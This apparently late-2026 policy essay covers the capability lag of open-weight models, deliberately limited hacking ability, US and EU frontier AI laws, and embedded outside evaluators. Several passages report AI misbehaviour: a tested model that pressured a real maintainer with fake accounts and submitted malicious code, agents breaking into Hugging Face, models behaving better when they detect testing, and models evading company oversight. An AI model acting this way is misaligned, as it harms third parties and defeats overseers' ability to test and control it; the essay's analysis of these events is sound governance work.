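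In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between a publicly available closed model first matching or beating its score and the release of its weights. The scores came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this measure, with Fable 5.1 as the closed model it matched. The lag falls to 52 days if the count ends at the launch of Moonshot's service, but for the next 12 days anyone who wanted to use the model had to go through Moonshot.

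Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Among older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so these figures show no steady trend. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was level with Fable 5 and 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December 2026.

The lag also grows between releases. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, but Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. People who rely on open models keep reaching the level that the leading developers had reached a few months earlier.

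Other measures produce different estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

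K3.1 Pro's results vary in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another index, between Fable 5.1 at 53 and Opus 5.5 at 58. But it came only 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which users had models carry out long tasks. A company choosing a replacement for a closed model would probably care more about that ranking.

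All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind a developer's best internal model may be longer, and outsiders cannot measure by how much.

Hosting could also help closed developers stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they may pull away by training directly on user feedback. A company collects that feedback when it hosts its model, but learns little from people who run published weights privately. Howard warned in 2023 that Google's services brought in data that improved its models, which then attracted more users. Interconnects considers the long-run gap more a question of economics than of ability, since someone has to keep paying for models that others can copy for free.

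### Do restricted abilities stay exclusive for longer?

General scores may not be a good measure of hacking ability, which Anthropic restricted in April. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure came from "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It warned that its results could not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

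Kimi K3 was much further behind the best closed models on hacking than its 95-day lag in general ability would suggest. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which would have been remarkable for any model a year earlier.

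Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that this ability kept rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It left both out of the training for the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

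Moonshot then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version on 81%. The earlier K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the security material therefore lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points, while the rest of the new training raised it by nearly fifty.

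AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days later. This lag is more than twice the 64-day lag in general ability.

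The restricted ability therefore stayed exclusive for longer, but only by about three months. Moonshot removed training data, which may account for some of that time, but K3 had also trailed further in hacking than in general ability. By November, a power company that Anthropic left out of its programme in April could download a model with comparable skills on these tests without asking anyone's permission. That wait of about seven months was within Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

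AISI values the seven-month delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. But seven months is a long time for a security firm that competes with Anthropic's chosen partners, because the firm loses business while it waits.

### Open release still depends on the developer

When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, it too decided which abilities everyone would get, and nobody outside the company could appeal. Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it notes that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to that principle, its open models will stay behind closed ones on hacking by design. If the closed developers stopped releasing their strongest models, the principle could hold Moonshot's models back as well.

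Other open developers have used similar discretion. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 during training for finding security flaws, then delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Moonshot released K3's weights on schedule but under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports.

One developer's restraint has limited effect when others publish anyway. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, higher than the model Moonshot had held back. The availability of other developers' models also gives users of open models some protection against any one developer's decision. They are more exposed if several developers stop publishing together, or if a government makes them stop. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls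 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment at the time. A publicly funded model would make users less dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, but no less dependent on that of governments.

### The dispute of July 2026

In the United States, Kimi K3's launch in mid-July alarmed officials, and the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes the dispute from the perspective of opponents of restrictions.

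The officials cited national security and theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers that were "stealing from our great companies". He meant distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Some claimed that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had told a Senate committee in June that the Chinese company Alibaba had run the largest known distillation campaign against it. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

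There was also a safety case for limits. When AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. Once Moonshot had published the weights, it could not fix this for everyone.

Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. It argued that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices and prevents the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. It also argued that customers want to control their own data and models and avoid being locked into one provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had become news. Anthropic did not sign, but said it opposed a ban. Masnick replied that the restrictions Anthropic did favour would remove everything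 that makes open models useful.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic earns its revenue from hosted models and has never published a model's weights. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the letter's point about lock-in fits what happened to Windsurf fairly well.

The theft argument was weaker for K3. Fable 5 and K3 were released only 37 days apart, and Masnick reports that several people he spoke to could not see how Moonshot would have had time to distill K3 from Fable 5. He also objects to the word "theft", because Anthropic and its competitors trained their own models on other people's writing, which in Anthropic's case included a library of pirated books.

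Distillation affects how widely power spreads, even if it isn't theft. A developer that trains on the answers of a competitor's model needs access to that model and then time to train, so Masnick expects distilled models to stay somewhat behind. Closed developers can therefore lengthen their lead by restricting access. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, a model that Anthropic offers to only 50 organisations is harder to catch up with than one it sells to everybody.

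Limits on using Chinese models within the United States would also have removed an alternative from law-abiding American firms, while attackers elsewhere kept their copies. Masnick adds that software developers around the world would keep building with open models, so the tools everyone relies on would end up being Chinese. Whatever officials had in mind in July, they did not stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's weights in December.

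### The software that runs open models

Weights need software to run them, and the people who maintain that software also have influence. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on people's own computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models could run on ordinary processors instead of expensive graphics chips, and said he wanted to put cloud technology "in the hands of users". Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio now depend on it.

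Lee and colleagues traced who wrote 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual volunteers contributed about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over much of the work. The companies that make the models did very little of it. For a typical model family, the model's maker contributed none of the changes that supported it.

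Chip companies had more at stake. Llama.cpp can use Vulkan, a standard meant to work on graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia wrote almost none of the project's Vulkan code before late 2024, but about half of the new changes by 2026. One of its additions used a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow. An open standard can thus come to work best on the products of an already dominant company.

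Hugging Face became the most central organisation. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the core team. It already hosted the models that people download, and its staff had helped write the tools that convert those models into llama.cpp's format and load them directly from its site. Lee and colleagues think it is becoming an organisation that everyone has to go through. They conclude that running models locally lets many more people take part, while control over which models are easy to find and run becomes concentrated in a few organisations.

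That control is much weaker than a hosting developer's. Llama.cpp is still free under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so if Hugging Face began to favour certain models, others could start a competing version. Hugging Face also cannot refuse a user who already has the program and the weights, or see what that user does with them. Counting accepted changes measures who did the work, which is a rough guide to who could steer the project. But a competing version would need skilled people to maintain it for years, and Gerganov's own company had not found a lasting way to pay for that before Hugging Face took the team on. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend steady public funding for such software, along with requirements that models be compatible with it.

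## What do existing laws require of developers?

Shevlane's reply to the worry about developers' power relied on rules that governments had not yet written. As of December 2026, California and the European Union (EU) have some such rules in force for developers of the most capable models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws can limit a developer's discretion by imposing three kinds of duty. A duty to withhold something dangerous, such as a model without adequate safeguards, stops the developer from being too lax. A duty to disclose leaves the decision with the developer but gives officials or the public the information they need to object. A duty to supply access stops the developer from refusing a particular inspector, researcher or customer. The four laws mostly impose duties to disclose. The EU can also keep a model off its market and make a developer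 open it to inspectors, but none of the laws requires a developer to accept a customer.

### Who must comply, and from when

California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The law, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

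New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as largely modelled on those two laws.

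| Law | Who must comply | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as New York |
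| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for the most advanced | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a large company far more. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The main penalty clauses of the three state laws also cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties but can't be fined under those clauses.

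The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect way to decide which developers the law covers. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that it is easy to measure and that a developer knows the figure before training starts. But more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a small amount of additional training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions.

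The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

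### What developers must disclose

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, which results would count as dangerous, how they address those risks, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

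Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use or copying, which covers both hosted services and open release. The definition would probably cover Project Glasswing too, although it excludes giving someone a model mainly for them to evaluate.

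The report must include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model, which is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating customer access. Anthropic's ban on using Fable 5 to build competing models would arguably belong in the report, but a decision to cut off a single customer, such as Windsurf, would not. The developer may put this information in a longer document, so a few lines deep in a system card, like those on Fable 5's hidden limits, would probably be enough.

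Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the first deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. All three states define these incidents narrowly, and the definitions may exclude events that many people would call critical, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A developer has to report such an event only if it causes death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report deception that happened in a test designed to provoke it.

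California's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the changes included counting some types of incident only if they cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Their reports matter because the developer writes nearly everything else that officials receive. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

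The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a register of large developers, which must file a statement every two years that identifies the company and its main owners. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the register and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. If the office took a broad view of transparency, it might be able to make developers publish how they select users for restricted models, but it could do little about a selection it disagreed with.

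The EU requires developers to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, and give certain information to businesses that build on their models. Developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents. The European Commission says most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance.

Disclosure can persuade a developer to change a policy, but it doesn't give anyone the power to overrule the developer. Anthropic made Fable 5's limits visible because researchers read about them and protested. They included customers and well-known critics whose opinions the company had reason to care about. A small firm that dislikes a published rule may have no such influence.

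### Models that stay inside the company

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so a model kept for their own staff doesn't need one. By itself, this would be a large gap, because the strongest models may now stay inside a company for months or never be released.

SB 53 partly fills the gap. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks.

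Without this duty, officials might learn about a dangerous internal model only after an accident or a leak. Staff told Mills about unreleased models that were hard to contain, and risks of that kind should appear in these summaries. A developer that withheld a required summary, or ignored its own framework, could face a penalty.

But officials depend heavily on the company's account. The company makes the assessment and writes the summary, and in California it may choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of the quarterly one. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the model itself or order the company to stop using it.

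The public does not see the summaries either. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries because they thought publication could threaten public safety. This concern is fair when an assessment describes how a model evaded its controls, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't learn that such a model exists. New York's law expressly lets officials pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's clause on sharing information mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries.

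The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk. A company that used an unreleased model to design the next one and pull ahead of its competitors would not have to report this unless it created such a risk. It also would not have to explain why its own mathematicians could use the model while others could not.

The EU's rules on internal models are harder to interpret. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act does not apply to models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a company can place a model on the market without selling it, by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with "systemic risk", which are advanced enough to cause serious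 harm across the EU. A developer whose European staff use such a model for everyday coding might therefore have to comply with the Act, but might not if it called the same work research.

A developer must also tell the European Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced, so officials may hear about the model well before release.

### Who can hold a model back?

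None of the three states lets officials block a release because a model is unsafe. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. This works as registration, and developers do not have to pass a safety test to register.

The states instead require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company commits in its framework to hold back a model until its safeguards pass certain tests, releasing the model early would break the law. This gives legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary. But the company chooses the tests, and it can weaken them later as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

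SB 53 does little to restrain a developer's decision to release a model, as the example of Fable 5 shows. British government researchers soon broke through that model's safeguards. California could seek a penalty if Anthropic had broken its own framework, failed to publish what the law requires, or made a misleading statement about the risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could not seek one just because Anthropic had misjudged the strength of a safeguard.

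The EU goes further. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Even before the Commission opens a formal case, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

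A recall works much better on a hosted model than on one whose weights are already public, because the developer can switch the hosted model off for European customers. In this respect structured access does what Shevlane hoped, because it gives the authorities a developer who can carry out a recall order.

How well the Commission can use these powers depends partly on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing and budget of the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

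Duties to withhold access also affect a developer's power over its customers. They stop the developer from admitting people it should refuse, but they can give it another reason to turn away legitimate users. A company that risks a fine for being too lax, but no penalty for being too strict, will tend to refuse doubtful cases. It can also cite safety when its real motive is commercial, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference.

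### Who can demand access?

The EU imposes the strongest duty on developers to supply access, but it gives that access to inspectors. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model when documents alone do not show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it may request access to the model, including its source code.

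Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights and the machines that host it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the inspectors are testing. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

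A developer usually decides who may test its model and on what terms, as Anthropic could with OpenAI's testing of Claude. The Commission's powers let it set the terms and the deadline instead. But the experts it appoints work on its behalf, so a university researcher with a different question gains no right to use the model.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates a smaller duty of this kind. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's safety and transparency requirements. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

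Shevlane also proposed a minimum level of access for researchers, which none of the four laws provides. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could widen access to computing power if the state funds it. Researchers could use such a cluster to run open-weight models, but it wouldn't give them access to closed ones.

### Does any law govern the choice of customers?

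The table puts the four questions about accountability to each law, for a decision to admit or refuse a customer.

| Law | Who decides? | By what criteria? | Who can see the decision? | Who can overturn a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Its own | The public sees general restrictions on use, but not individual decisions | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Its own | The same, though the state may add reporting duties | Nobody |
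| SB 315 | The developer | Its own | The same; an auditor checks compliance with safety and transparency duties from 2028 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the Commission restricts the model | Its own, subject to the duty to reduce systemic risks | The Commission can request information it needs to check compliance | Nobody |

All four laws therefore govern safety and leave the choice of customers to the developer. A power company that wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 could not have used any of them to find out why Anthropic had not selected it or to challenge the decision. In California, only the Attorney General can sue developers for the law's civil penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private parties from suing under them.

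The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is open to companies that have built an AI system on someone else's model. They can complain if the model's provider has broken its duties on matters such as documentation, copyright or security. Windsurf could have qualified to use the channel, but losing access is not among the listed grounds for complaint. A business that never got access would not qualify, because it would not have built a system on the model.

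The law protects developers from the Commission much better than it protects customers from developers. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written response, and show the company the evidence on request. None of these laws would have required Anthropic to hear Windsurf's side before cutting off its supply. Other areas of law, such as contract or competition law, might help some customers, but they were not written for these decisions.

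A developer could make its own selection rules binding under the state laws. If its safety framework treated restricted access as a safeguard and set out who qualified, departing from those rules could lead to a penalty. The rejected applicant still wouldn't get access, and the developer could rewrite the rules afterwards, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

California's legislators had some excuse for ignoring how developers choose their customers. When they passed SB 53 in 2025, leading developers generally sold their best models to anyone who would pay, and the legislators were worried about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Illinois has less of an excuse, because its governor signed SB 315, which copied California's approach, three months after Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.

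### The bills in Congress

Federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would set national requirements for transparency and incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and provide for independent organisations to verify what developers do. It would also write CAISI, the government's model-testing body, into law.

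These duties resemble the state ones but would be backed by a federal authority. They would give officials more information about a developer's safety work, though transparency and verification alone would not entitle a customer to access or an appeal.

The most disputed part of the draft is preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would block states from regulating AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. States would largely keep their authority over AI deployment and consumer uses, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A future state law on refusing customers might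 therefore survive if courts treated it as a rule about deployment, but a developer would surely argue that it was not.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption is so sweeping. Supporters of preemption can reply that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. The state laws already address part of that problem in a milder way, by letting officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Illinois allows this only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

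The full draft has not become law. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced one part of it as a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. De Mooy cites this proposal and the full draft in criticising Executive Order 14409, under which the White House set up its own review of frontier models without waiting for Congress.

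SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the federal government can already displace some of California's duties through the terms of its AI contracts, without any new federal law. A three-year freeze would have a wider effect. If Congress passed one in 2027 and it covered SB 315, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

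## Can outside evaluators hold developers to account?

The state laws on frontier AI rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. An outside evaluator can check these claims by testing the model, reading company records or questioning staff. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work in their offices, and the British and US governments had their own testing institutes.

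Evaluators can make a developer less secretive without making it less powerful. If an evaluator finds that a safeguard is weak, the public learns something the developer might have kept quiet. But the developer loses power only if someone, such as a regulator that can fine it or a board that can delay a release, can use that finding to make it act. In Bovens's terms, evaluators can question a developer and pass judgement, but someone else usually has to impose the consequences.

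### What each level of access reveals

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, who study AI governance, applied Shevlane's idea to outside researchers. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), they classified the kinds of access a developer could give, checked which kinds published safety research had used, and interviewed researchers about their needs. They found that too little access often held research back, and that needs varied greatly between fields. They proposed research services that would give each project only the access it needed, without handing over the weights.

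At the lowest level of access, evaluators can do only what customers can, which is send queries and read the answers. It is harder to show through queries that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and the tasks were too easy to find the limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

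Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Their answers alone may not reveal the difference. An evaluator who can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can look for a pattern that accompanies this detection, then suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Fine-tuning helps evaluators find hidden abilities. By training the model briefly on a task that it refuses or does badly, they can find out whether it already had the ability and how easily a customer could bring it out.

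Evaluators may also get a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which developers often hide from customers. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shared this for their most capable internal models, along with unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR organised the exercise around companies instead of product launches, so it could cover models that the companies might never release publicly.

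Even full access to a model does not show evaluators how the company operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the danger from a model used internally depends partly on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models itself and was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but a test shortly before release does come too late to prevent an accident during training.

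Documents and interviews let an evaluator compare a company's claims with its records. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

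### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions.

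Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk assessments, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

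In its first large project under this access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

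### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the quality of the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had already published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, Constantin (2026) reported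 in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved will have access to a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many records of past runs. Transluce rejects the description "employee-level" for this access. Staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

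The ban on publishing about internal models matters because those models may be the strongest and the least visible. Transluce will see at least one internal model, but the public will learn only about models it can already use.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI's safety programme fell far short of the company's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes OpenAI's decision to choose credible organisations and voluntarily let them do useful work. Because the programme is voluntary, nobody could force OpenAI to continue it.

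### The government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer to pick it as an evaluator, but it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. OpenAI named the British and US institutes among the organisations it worked with.

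Anthropic also let the British institute test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The incident embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but the institute still published a report in August, and it no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

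The US counterpart, CAISI, can examine open-weight models without their developers' help, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it? | What can it see? | Who can redact or delay its findings? | Can it stop a release or internal use? |
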